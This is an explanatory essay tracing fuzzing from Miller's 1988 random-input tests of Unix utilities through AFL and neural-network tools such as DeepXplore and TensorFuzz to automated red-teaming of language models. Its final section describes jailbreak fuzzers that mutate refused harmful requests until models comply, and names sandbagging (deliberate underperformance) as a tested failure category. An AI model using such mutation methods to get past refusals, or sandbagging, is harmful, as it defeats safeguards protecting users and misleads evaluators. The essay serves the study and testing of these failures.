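# Fuzzing as a model of adversarial failure search, from Unix utilities to neural networks

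## Field trials: random input against Unix utilities, and the step to guided search

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a program, the fuzzer, generates many inputs, runs the software under test (the target) on each one, and records which ones make it fail. The practice began under that name in 1988, as a student project in a course Barton Miller taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since built their own fuzzing services, and security analysts use fuzzing to look for holes an attacker could exploit.

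Over the past decade researchers have applied the same kind of search to neural networks and language models, but two parts of it do not transfer easily. The first is the oracle, which every fuzzer needs to decide whether the target's behaviour on an input counts as a failure. Unlike a crash, a bad answer from a chatbot is often hard to recognise. The second is coverage, a measure of how much of the target's internal behaviour the tests have exercised, which most modern fuzzers use to guide the search. In an ordinary program one can count pieces of code, but it is much less clear what to count in a trained model. Both ideas have simple, exact meanings in ordinary software, where the evidence also goes back furthest.

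### A noisy phone line

On a stormy night in the early autumn of 1988, Miller dialled in from home to his office Unix system over a modem without error correction. Noise on the line added stray characters to whatever he typed. Users of such modems expected this, but it was surprising that the stray characters crashed the programs reading them, including text editors and network tools in everyday use. The story appears in *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter of a textbook that Miller co-wrote (the chapter once misprints the year as 1998).

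Miller put the puzzle on the project list for his graduate course on operating systems. Three teams tried it, and only the team of Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) describes an earlier random testing tool, "The Monkey", which Apple built in 1983 to send random user actions to programs for the unreleased Macintosh. The Wisconsin students ran one crude test on dozens of programs on several systems, then debugged the failures to find their causes.

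*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes two tools, fuzz and ptyjig. Fuzz prints a stream of random characters. Its options set the length of the stream and whether it includes control characters and zero bytes, and it can save the stream to a file so that a tester can replay a failing run. The command `fuzz 100000 -o outfile | deqn` sends up to 100,000 random characters to deqn, a program that formats equations. Screen editors such as vi can't be tested this way because they need a terminal. For those the team wrote ptyjig, which imitates a terminal in software and passes the stream through it.

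The oracle classed each run as a crash, a hang or a success. A program crashed if it ended abnormally and left a core file, a dump of its memory. It hung if it kept running without output while input was still available, or kept printing after its input had stopped; the team typically gave such a program another five minutes. Any other run counted as a success, whatever the program printed. The textbook chapter notes that a Java compiler that output the Gettysburg Address in Latin would therefore pass. The advantage is that nobody has to write down the correct output, so one script can test any program on any system. Miller's project page, UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, gives this as the reason results are comparable across vendors.

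### The 1990 results

The study, published in 1990, covered 88 utilities, the small standard programs that come with Unix, on seven versions of the system. The team tested most utilities with twelve kinds of random stream, which were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without control characters and with or without zero bytes. On one version, the team tested only csh, a command shell. On the other six, the share of utilities that crashed or hung ranged from 24.5% (12 of 49, on IBM's AIX) to 33.3% (25 of 75, on a Hewlett-Packard machine). The programs that failed included vi, emacs and csh, which many users had open all day.

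AIX was a released commercial product that had gone through product testing, yet a quarter of its utilities still failed when given random characters. Miller and colleagues concluded that their method finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find. One system is weak evidence for such a general claim, though nothing in the later trials counts against it.

Most of the causes were elementary:

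- The program cb, which tidies the layout of C code, copied characters into an array until it met a particular character, and never checked whether the array was full. Errors of this type were among the most common.
- The network programs ftp and telnet crashed through `gets()`, a library routine that reads a line of any length into a space of fixed size. The Internet worm of 1988 had entered machines through the same routine.
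- The debugger adb had a loop that waited for the end of a line without checking for the end of the file, so a file that stopped in mid-line hung it.
- The unit converter units caught arithmetic errors, added one to a count of them, and went back to the faulty instruction, where the same error occurred again.

One csh failure began with the string `!o%8f` in the random input. In csh, an exclamation mark means "repeat the last command that began with the following characters". There was no such command, so csh built an error message beginning with `o%8f` and passed it to a printing routine, which treats `%8f` as an instruction to print a number eight columns wide. No number had been supplied, and the version of csh on the VAX, a Digital Equipment machine, crashed. The team then wrote a variant by hand that set the width to 888,888,888 columns, and most versions of csh hung while printing spaces.

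The attitude behind the method matters as much as the tools. Miller's team presumed that the programs contained failures and fixed in advance what would count as one, so nobody could argue afterwards that some odd output was acceptable. They also let a machine pick inputs that a designer or tester would be unlikely to think of, such as `!o%8f`. Programmers who test their own work tend to bring to the tests the same assumptions about input that they built into the code, and generating input at random avoids those assumptions.

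### Four repeats

Miller's classes repeated the trial four times. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) tested Unix again and added graphical programs. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (Forrester and Miller, 2000) tested Windows programs. Miller, Cooksey and Moore tested programs on Apple's Mac OS X, and *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) returned to command-line programs. For graphical programs, the table counts only failures on valid events, meaning keystrokes and mouse actions that any user could produce.

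| Year | Targets | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command line, six Unix systems | 49–85 per system | 24.5–33.3% |
| 1995 | Command line, seven commercial Unix systems | 60–80 per system | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Command line, Linux | 55 | 5 (9%) |
| 1995 | Command line, GNU (free software) | 47 | 3 (6%) |
| 1995 | Graphical, Unix | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| 2000 | Graphical, Windows NT 4.0 | 33 | 15 (45%) |
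| 2000 | Graphical, Windows 2000 | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| 2006 | Command line, Mac OS X | 135 | 10 (7%) |
| 2006 | Graphical, Mac OS X | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| 2020 | Command line, Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) |
| 2020 | Command line, macOS | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| 2020 | Command line, FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) |

In 1995, Miller's group at Wisconsin could not crash any network service or the server that draws windows on a Unix screen. But roughly 40% of the bugs from 1990 remained in exactly the same form. The group had published its tools, the random streams and the faulty lines of code, and people had downloaded more than 2,000 copies. The group found it hard to understand why a vendor would pass up a free source of improvements.

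The failure rates in the table are hard to compare over time because the inputs grew. Earlier trials stopped at 100 kilobytes, while the 2020 files ran to about 100 megabytes. The 2020 paper concludes that things "have not gotten better", and the Linux rate rose from 9% to 12%, but three of the nine Linux failures (an assembler, a calculator and a debugger) needed more than a megabyte of input. Without those three, the count is 6 of 74 programs, or 8%. Linux had therefore roughly stood still by the old test, which is still a poor result after twenty-five years of free tools.

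The rise in graphical failures from 26% to 73% is hard to interpret for a different reason. The platform changed every time the year did, and according to the textbook chapter, nobody can separate the two effects. Windows allows a closer comparison. For *Fuzzing In The Year 2000* (2019), engineers at the security company Trail of Bits ran the original tools against modern Windows programs. Malformed window messages, the internal signals by which Windows passes input to a program, had crashed or frozen every program tested in 2000 and did the same to 93% of those tested in 2019.

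The trials show that failures are common in programs that people trust, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one. Some developers told Miller's group that the bugs did not reflect realistic use and were not worth fixing. The group replied in its 2006 paper that people who develop security exploits are especially fond of such bugs. An attacker looks for inputs that no ordinary user would send, so their rarity in normal use is no protection. The results on valid events are a more direct answer to the developers, since a careless user at a keyboard could produce any of those events.

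### Hostile reviews

The first journal to see the 1988 results sent back reviews that the textbook chapter calls "brutal". One reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. The paper had too little formal prose and too few equations for the software engineering of the day. Miller and colleagues remember the response as "outright hostile and insulting". Both accounts are Miller's own, but others had also expressed a low opinion of random testing. Glenford Myers's 1979 book on software testing had dismissed randomly generated test cases as "at best, an inefficient and ad hoc approach to testing". The computing journal *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in December 1990.

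The authors had never offered random input as a rival to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Their stated aim was "to complement, not replace, existing test procedures". Verifying every utility in an operating system was too big a job, and a test that took little effort and found real bugs was better than waiting. They also wrote that the tests were not exhaustive and that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. Their reviewers seem to have missed how much they conceded, and the later record of heavily fuzzed programs supports their caution.

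Random characters also rarely got deep into a program, because a typical program checks that its input has a valid format before doing any work, and random bytes rarely pass. When the 1995 team tested graphical programs, completely random messages mostly exercised the code that handles the message format. The more valid structure the team put into the input, the further it reached and the more bugs it found. However, someone has to write down that structure for each kind of input. The alternative is to observe the target as it runs and use its behaviour to identify which inputs get further into the program.

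### AFL and the coverage-guided loop

Michal Zalewski wrote American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) while at Google and released it in November 2013, according to the textbook chapter *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026). Its successor, AFL++, split off in 2017 and is still being developed.

AFL starts from existing inputs, called seeds, and mutates them, changing them at random or by rule to make new test inputs. The inputs it keeps for further mutation form the corpus. Like other coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL keeps a mutated input when it exercises something new inside the target.

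AFL has to monitor the target as it runs to detect what is new, so a special compiler adds a few instructions at each branch point, where the program can go one way or another. Zalewski explains these instructions in AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*. Each location in the code gets a random number at compile time. When the program jumps from a location numbered *p* to one numbered *c*, the added code computes *c* XOR (*p* shifted right by one bit). XOR combines two numbers bit by bit. The result selects an entry in a table of 65,536 one-byte counters, which the fuzzer can also read, and the code adds 1 to that entry. Each entry thus counts one kind of jump. Without the shift, a jump from A to B would look the same as a jump from B to A, because XOR gives the same result in either order.

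The loop itself runs as follows.

1. Choose an input from the corpus. At the start this means one of the seeds. Later AFL gives preference to small, fast inputs that between them cover every jump seen so far.
2. Mutate it. AFL begins with systematic changes: it flips bits in sequence, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as the largest possible integer. After that it piles up random changes and splices inputs together.
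3. Run the target on the result, with a time limit of about five times its normal running time. If the target crashes or overruns the limit, record a failure. The oracle is still essentially the one from 1988.
4. Read the table of jumps, and sort each count into a range: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, or 128 and more.
5. Add the mutated input to the corpus if the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, or if the count for a known jump fell into a new range. Otherwise throw the input away. Then return to step 1.

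Suppose the first run goes through blocks of code A→B→C→D→E. A second run through A→B→C→A→E is worth keeping because the jumps C→A and A→E are new. A later run that goes through A→B→C three times before moving on to D and E has no new jumps, and is worth keeping only because A→B now occurs three times instead of once. A run is not worth keeping just because a loop repeats 48 times instead of 47.

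The record is approximate because two different jumps can land on the same table entry. By Zalewski's figures, this happens to about 7% of jumps in a program with 10,000 branch points and to 30% in one with 50,000. In step 5, AFL collects new behaviour rather than failures, on the assumption that bugs are in code that few inputs reach. Researchers who later applied the idea to neural networks needed a substitute for jumps. One candidate was neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a threshold.

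Zalewski tested how much coverage feedback helps by fuzzing GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. The seed was a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of code. Blind fuzzing, which ignores coverage, reached 228 blocks in a comparable number of cycles, and its best input reproduced only the first four bytes of a valid edit list. AFL reached 1,765 blocks and built an edit list with four complete sections, without any description of the format.

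That difference is large, but it comes from one program and was reported by the tool's own author. The gap was smaller in a companion experiment, where Zalewski started from a valid edit list and allowed only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452. A good seed can make up for much of the missing feedback. Despite its extra coverage, AFL found only one crash, while blind fuzzing found none.

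### Four exact bytes

Suppose a program crashes only when four particular bytes of its input have the right values. Each byte can take 256 values, so a blind fuzzer that chooses all four at random triggers the crash with probability 1/256⁴ per try. On average it needs 2³² tries, about 4.3 billion.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one after another, and goes on to the next check only if the last one succeeded. Each correct byte then leads to a new jump, and the fuzzer keeps the input that produced it. Let the seed have all four bytes wrong, and let every mutation take the latest kept input and set one of its four bytes, picked at random, to a random value. A mutation picks the byte that matters next with probability 1/4 and gives it the right value with probability 1/256. Together that is 1/1,024, so each byte takes 1,024 tries on average, and all four take

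4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries.

Guided search is about a million times faster here, entirely because the fuzzer can save partial successes and build on them.

If the program compares all four bytes in a single operation, the fuzzer loses this gain, even though the bug is the same. An input with three correct bytes takes the same path through the code as an input with none, so the table records nothing new and the fuzzer discards the input. Because the fuzzer keeps no partly correct inputs, single-byte mutations of the seed never reach the crash. A fuzzer that randomises all four bytes together again needs 4.3 billion tries.

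*AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) lists multi-byte comparisons among the typical roadblocks for guided fuzzers and describes two tools for getting past them. laf-intel splits each comparison into single-byte checks when the target is compiled, so the fuzzer gets feedback for each byte it matches. RedQueen monitors the values that the program compares and copies the expected one into the input. Fioraldi and colleagues also evaluated a selection of recent fuzzing techniques and found that each could improve results on some targets and worsen them on others.

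## Controlled experiments on neural networks: DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and the dispute over coverage

AFL depends on different inputs taking different paths through a program's code, but in a neural network the paths barely differ. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which computes a single number from the outputs of earlier neurons. In code, a layer is little more than a matrix multiplication. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain that the branches in such code depend mostly on the size of the matrices, so different inputs often run the same lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested fifteen networks and found that for most of them a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. After such a run, AFL would have almost no new jumps left to find.

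The old oracle also fails, because a network that mislabels an object still exits normally, and Miller's students would have counted that as a success. People can label test images by hand, but not as fast as a fuzzer produces them.

### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues, at Columbia and Lehigh universities, proposed a substitute for each missing part. To measure coverage they count neurons. If *N* is the set of neurons in the network and *T* the set of test inputs, neuron coverage is

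|{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* is a threshold such as 0. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all" where its text means "for some". Read literally, it would count only neurons that every test activates, and adding a test could never raise coverage.) If a picture of a red car pushes five of a network's eight neurons above the threshold, coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. A second picture raises it only by activating one of the other three.

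DeepXplore uses differential testing as its oracle, running one input through several systems built for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign of error. Testers of C compilers and PDF viewers had used this method before. If one driving network steers left on an image and two others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to specify the correct angle to find this out. In the paper's opening example, a driving network correctly turns left on a photograph of a road but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

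Differential testing misses any mistake that all the systems share. Pei and colleagues think this rarely matters, because most networks are built and trained independently. That seems optimistic, since the networks they compared were mostly trained on the same data. The method also works poorly when the networks are nearly identical. The search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two versions of a small network whose training sets differed by one image in 60,000.

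The search itself starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* at random and changes the input *x* so as to increase

Σ(k≠j) Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network *k* that *x* belongs to class *c*. The sum is high as long as the other networks keep their original answer. Subtracting Fⱼ(x)[c] rewards changes that make network *j* less confident of that answer. fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated, so the last term favours inputs that increase coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

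Suppose three networks each give "car" a confidence of 0.9, and λ₁ is 1. Without the coverage term, the seed image scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. An altered image that gets 0.8 from two networks and 0.3 from the third scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the search moves towards it.

To find such images, DeepXplore computes the gradient of the total score, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect it. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the score, and repeats this until network *j* disagrees with the others. Rules specific to each kind of input keep the result realistic. For instance, one rule for photographs allows only uniform brightening or darkening, and on Android apps the search may add entries to the manifest file but not remove any.

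DeepXplore is therefore related to fuzzing, but it doesn't mutate inputs at random. As in the four-byte example, its search builds on partial successes. The network's confidence scores measure partial success at every step, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the input next.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, frames from a car's camera, PDF files and Android apps. With 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. The paper's summary figure is one failure-inducing input per second on a laptop, but the first disagreement took about 0.2 seconds on digits and more than 6 seconds on Android apps.

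The group also retrained three digit-recognition networks after adding 100 of the new inputs to the training data, with the majority answer as the label. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. (An adversarial image is one altered, usually very slightly, to make a network misclassify it.) These were tiny networks on an easy task, and the retraining test did not include the other twelve.

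All these results come from the full objective, so they don't show what the coverage term contributes. For that, Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits with and without it:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | Disagreements with it | Average distance from seed without | Average distance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
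| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found by between 10% and 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that a raw count is a poor measure, since one fault can produce any number of similar images, and that the term makes the findings more diverse. They measure diversity as the distance, summed over pixels, between each new image and its seed. This shows that the images changed more, but the experiment didn't test whether they exposed a wider range of faults.

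### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow, both at Google Brain, stayed closer to AFL with TensorFuzz. It keeps a corpus of inputs, picks one with a bias toward recent additions, and mutates it at random. It adds noise to images, and deletes, inserts or replaces a character in text. It then runs the network on the mutated input and checks for failure using a test written by the user.

TensorFuzz's coverage rule treats the activations, or outputs, of a chosen set of neurons as the coordinates of a point. The fuzzer adds a new input to the corpus if its point is farther than a set distance *L* from the point of every earlier input. Suppose a network has two recorded neurons, *L* is 1, and the only earlier input produced the point (2.0, 0.5). The fuzzer discards a mutated input that produces (2.3, 0.9), which is 0.5 away, and keeps one that produces (3.0, 1.5), which is about 1.4 away. Without a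 minimum distance, it would keep almost every input, because almost every input produces slightly different activations. The user has to find a good *L* by trial and choose which neurons to record. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by recording only the network's final scores or the layer just before them.

The TensorFuzz paper compares the tool with random search on three problems. The first used a digit classifier trained with deliberately faulty arithmetic, so that rare inputs would produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. None of the images in MNIST, the standard digit collection, triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found a failing input in all 10 runs, while random search found none in 10 runs of 100,000 samples each. The fault was planted, but the problem suits fuzzing well. The oracle is as exact as a crash, and a gradient is of little help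 because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

The next experiment, another case of differential testing, compared a digit classifier that stored its numbers in 32 bits with a copy reduced to 16 bits, as engineers do to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the seed images it tried, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

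TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, to search for inputs that would make it output any of ten forbidden words. TensorFuzz got the model to output six of them, and random search got one. Both also made the model repeat words, the other failure they searched for. Each method ran only once, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The 16-bit experiment also shows why none of these counts is a failure rate. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 ordinary images, but TensorFuzz found a disagreement near most of the images it tried. Likewise, DeepXplore's 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 seeds on each Android detector don't mean that the detectors fail on every app. Both tools search for failures and stop when they find one, so their results don't measure how often a user would encounter one. Estimating that would require inputs sampled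 from actual use.

### The case against neuron coverage

Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor measure of how thoroughly a network had been tested. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random images from the MNIST test set bring it close to 100%, which leaves a fuzzer little new coverage to find. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) adds that corner-case failures remain even at 100% coverage. That alone doesn't discredit the measure, because a program can also have bugs after tests have run every line, but full coverage of a program usually takes some work to reach.

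Pei and colleagues got a very different result on the same images, with the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 covering only 58% to 84% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks. The threshold probably explains most of the gap. They rescaled the neurons' outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counted only values above 0.75, whereas under the usual definition any value above 0 counts. The score therefore depends heavily on a threshold that the tester picks, and no property of the network determines which threshold is right.

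*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) raised a more basic objection. Tools such as DeepXplore search for failures and for coverage at the same time, so when they find many failures, the result may be due entirely to the part of the search that looks for failures. Li and colleagues thought this explanation more likely because their preliminary tests found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour, so a search would find them in any region. DeepXplore's own results are consistent with this explanation, since its runs without the coverage term found more disagreements.

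Dong, Liu and colleagues ran the largest study of the period, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three standard methods for making adversarial examples, and retrained each one separately on the results of each attack. They then computed 25 metrics for the resulting 100 networks, which took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. One metric, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an input must be altered before the network can classify it differently. Its rank correlation with neuron coverage was slightly negative, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1.

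This result bears only indirectly on coverage-guided testing, though people often cite it against the practice. Dong and colleagues held the test set fixed, varied the network, and found that networks whose neurons activate more readily on a given set of images are no more robust. A tester wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures in a given network. The study's retraining results are more directly relevant. When adding adversarial examples raised coverage by more, the retrained network was no more robust. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because retraining can produce what amounts to a new network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software changes one piece of the program.

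In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets with neuron coverage as a goal. Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' predictions fell into fewer classes. This is the most damaging of the early results because it means that a tester who pursues coverage may end up with a worse test set than one who ignores it.

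Most of this work used small image classifiers. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, tried a more realistic task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They counted an altered image as a bug if it made the detector's accuracy drop sharply, then repeated the procedure with the added condition that the image must raise coverage. Retraining on the bugs gave average relative improvements of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of alteration. They found no benefit from the coverage condition. The comparison is unusually clean because the two procedures differ only in that condition.

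In partial defence of coverage, coverage-guided search seems to find different kinds of failure from methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and confirmed that the gradient methods find more defects. But retraining a network on those defects did not repair the ones that coverage-guided search had found, so a tester who used only gradient methods would probably miss some failures. However, inputs that raised coverage were no better than others for retraining.

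### Newer measures, and coverage in 2026

Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to count and looked for alternatives. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, argue that covering a program's branches is useful because the branches make up its logic, but nobody knows whether activating one more neuron exercises new logic in a network. They work backwards from the network's output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it, then keep the neurons that contributed most in each layer, which they call a critical decision path. Images of similar cats tend to share a path that differs from those for dogs. The method groups the paths from the training data into clusters and scores a test set by how much its paths add to those clusters.

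The paths seem to matter to the network's decisions. When Xie and colleagues blanked out the neurons along them, 98.9% of predictions changed on average. Their measure also distinguished between test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors, which earlier measures had failed to do. This evidence is better than any for neuron coverage, but it comes from the people who proposed the measure and doesn't show that a search guided by paths finds more failures.

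In 2023, Yuan and colleagues published NLC, a measure that replaces the threshold with how widely the neurons' outputs vary over a test set and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

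Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed updating the score only when it rises. But then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5 and stops there, while if the ±10 pair comes first, it stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues saw the score fall by up to 10.42% because of order alone. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

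Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a search. Guiding a search is a different use of coverage from judging whether a network has been tested enough, though the two are easily confused. A fuzzer only needs a signal that tends to lead it to new behaviour. That signal doesn't need a maximum, and TensorFuzz's distance rule, like NLC, has none. Judging whether testing is sufficient requires much more, and no measure for networks is yet good enough to play the role that code coverage plays for programs.

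Despite the criticism, researchers are still developing new coverage measures, in a field surveyed by *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), and the original measure remains in use. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a fuzzer that keeps an input if it activates a new neuron or causes a failure. In the same time, it processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a one-at-a-time fuzzer and found up to four times as many failures. Zhang and Sui credit the gain in speed mainly to testing many inputs in parallel.

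Coverage plays a minor part in their design. To choose which inputs to mutate next, the fuzzer gives 100 points for a failure and 10 for a newly activated neuron. About half of the mutations follow a gradient. The targets are image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters, which is very small for 2026. The oracle is also simple, because any change of class within a small permitted range of alterations counts as a failure. No such rule works for a chatbot's free-text answers, so testers usually have another model judge them.

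## Red-team tests of language models: mutated prompts and automated judges

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave so that its developer can fix problems before users run into them. Testers originally wrote prompts (the text a user sends to the model) by hand, one at a time. In automated red-teaming, software writes the prompts, and the process follows much the same loop as a fuzzer.

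| Part of the loop | Fuzzing a program | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A valid input file | A prompt, often a harmful request that the model refuses |
| Mutation | Flipped bits, spliced files | Swapped words, or a rewrite by another model |
| Oracle | Crash or hang | A judge: a model or classifier that labels each response |
| Coverage | Jumps between blocks of code | Variety among the prompts, or the number of categories of harm in which the model has failed |

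Seeds and mutation transfer easily from software fuzzing to language models. The automated judge has turned out to be the weakest part of the method, and the substitutes for coverage are also weaker than coverage itself. AFL records which jumps a program makes while processing an input, whereas variety among prompts describes only the inputs.

### Models that write the questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

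In one variation, the group prompted the question-writing model with some of its earlier questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. These examples worked much like a fuzzer's corpus. In another, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier gave the chatbot's reply a high score. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The model kept producing one kind of question that worked, despite a penalty meant to prevent this. AFL's coverage rule guards against such repetition.

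Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier could raise many false alarms. In that case, testers should treat the flagged replies only as candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm.

The name "fuzzing" entered red-team testing with tools that search for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) follows AFL's design but has a language model rewrite the prompts, because AFL's mutations were made for binary data and turn sentences into nonsense. FuzzLLM and LLM-Fuzzer also build or mutate jailbreak templates. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), automated attack tools typically measure success with an automated judge or by searching the response for refusal phrases. TensorFuzz had avoided the difficulty of judging responses because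 it looked for ten forbidden words, which a program can check exactly.

### Red-teaming as a search problem

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the task down as an optimisation problem. Let *A* be a set of prompts, and let Vⱼ(p) be a detector's score, from 0 to 1, for how badly the model fails in category *j* when given prompt *p*. The search tries to maximise

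Σ(p∈A) Σⱼ wⱼ · Vⱼ(p)

subject to |A| ≤ 1,000, D(A) ≥ 0.7 and C(A) ≥ 0.8.

The weights wⱼ set the importance of each category. D(A) measures how varied the prompts are. C(A) is the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. The six categories include leaks of private data, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

C(A) has the same form as neuron coverage, with categories in place of neurons. However, a category counts as covered only once the model has failed in it, whereas a harmless input can activate a neuron. With six categories, a score of 0.8 requires failures in at least five, so a model that never sandbagged and never misused a tool could not reach that score, however thorough the testing. C(A) therefore measures how widely failures are spread across the categories, and a low score does not mean that the testing was incomplete.

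The search starts from hand-picked seeds. Another model generates candidate prompts for each category, and the search repeatedly mutates them, keeping those that raise the detector's score or add variety. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the method found 47 validated failures. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12, random prompts 5, standard jailbreak templates 18, and an earlier automated tool 23.

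Wei and colleagues then removed the constraints one at a time:

| Search | Failures | Categories with failures | New types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 |
| No diversity rule | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 |
| No coverage rule | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 |

Without the diversity rule, the search could repeat one successful pattern, as in the "invisible" questions, and it found fewer distinct failures. Dropping the coverage rule barely changed the total but left four categories empty. Removing the limit on prompts added five failures, but the reported efficiency fell from 4.7 to 1.1. If those figures are failures per hundred prompts, as they appear to be in the other rows, the unlimited run used about 4,700 prompts.

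How reliable the 47 are depends on how they were validated. The detector combines keyword patterns, similarity to known bad responses, and behavioural signs such as unusual length or hedging. It was 89% accurate. Experts scored the validated cases and audited a sample for false alarms, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed. One failure in the private-data category involved personal details that the model had made up, which may be undesirable but is not a leak.

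The paper's tables also give inconsistent results for the method without its mutation step. One gives 42 failures at 76% detection accuracy, the other 35 at 88%. In the comparison with human experts, only the automated search selected prompts by the detector's score, so any errors in the detector would probably inflate the automated count more than the experts'.

### 312 apparent failures

Moshood and colleagues at Oregon State University checked every apparent failure by hand. They started from the system cards of two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A system card is a developer's account of how a model behaves and how it was tested. They used 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark as seeds and mutated them in seven ways.

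The fuzzer picked a prompt and a type of mutation at random. It then checked that the mutated prompt was grammatical, reasonably natural and, for most types, close in meaning to the original. Prompts that passed went back into the pool for further mutation. This process did not use the models' responses, so it was blind fuzzing. Five runs of 20 minutes each, followed by some filtering, produced 1,836 mutated prompts, which the group sent to both models.

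Three classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance by majority vote. A pair counted as a candidate failure if the model had refused the seed but appeared to comply with the mutated version. There were 312 candidates, 126 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 186 from GPT-5.5. Three researchers examined each one and confirmed 19, or 6.1%.

| Last mutation applied | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
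| Paraphrase the whole request | 95 | 8 |
| Replace words with near-synonyms | 50 | 4 |
| Replace one identity group with another | 100 | 3 |
| Insert an adjective or adverb | 32 | 3 |
| Delete an adjective or adverb | 33 | 1 |
| Change first person to third | 1 | 0 |
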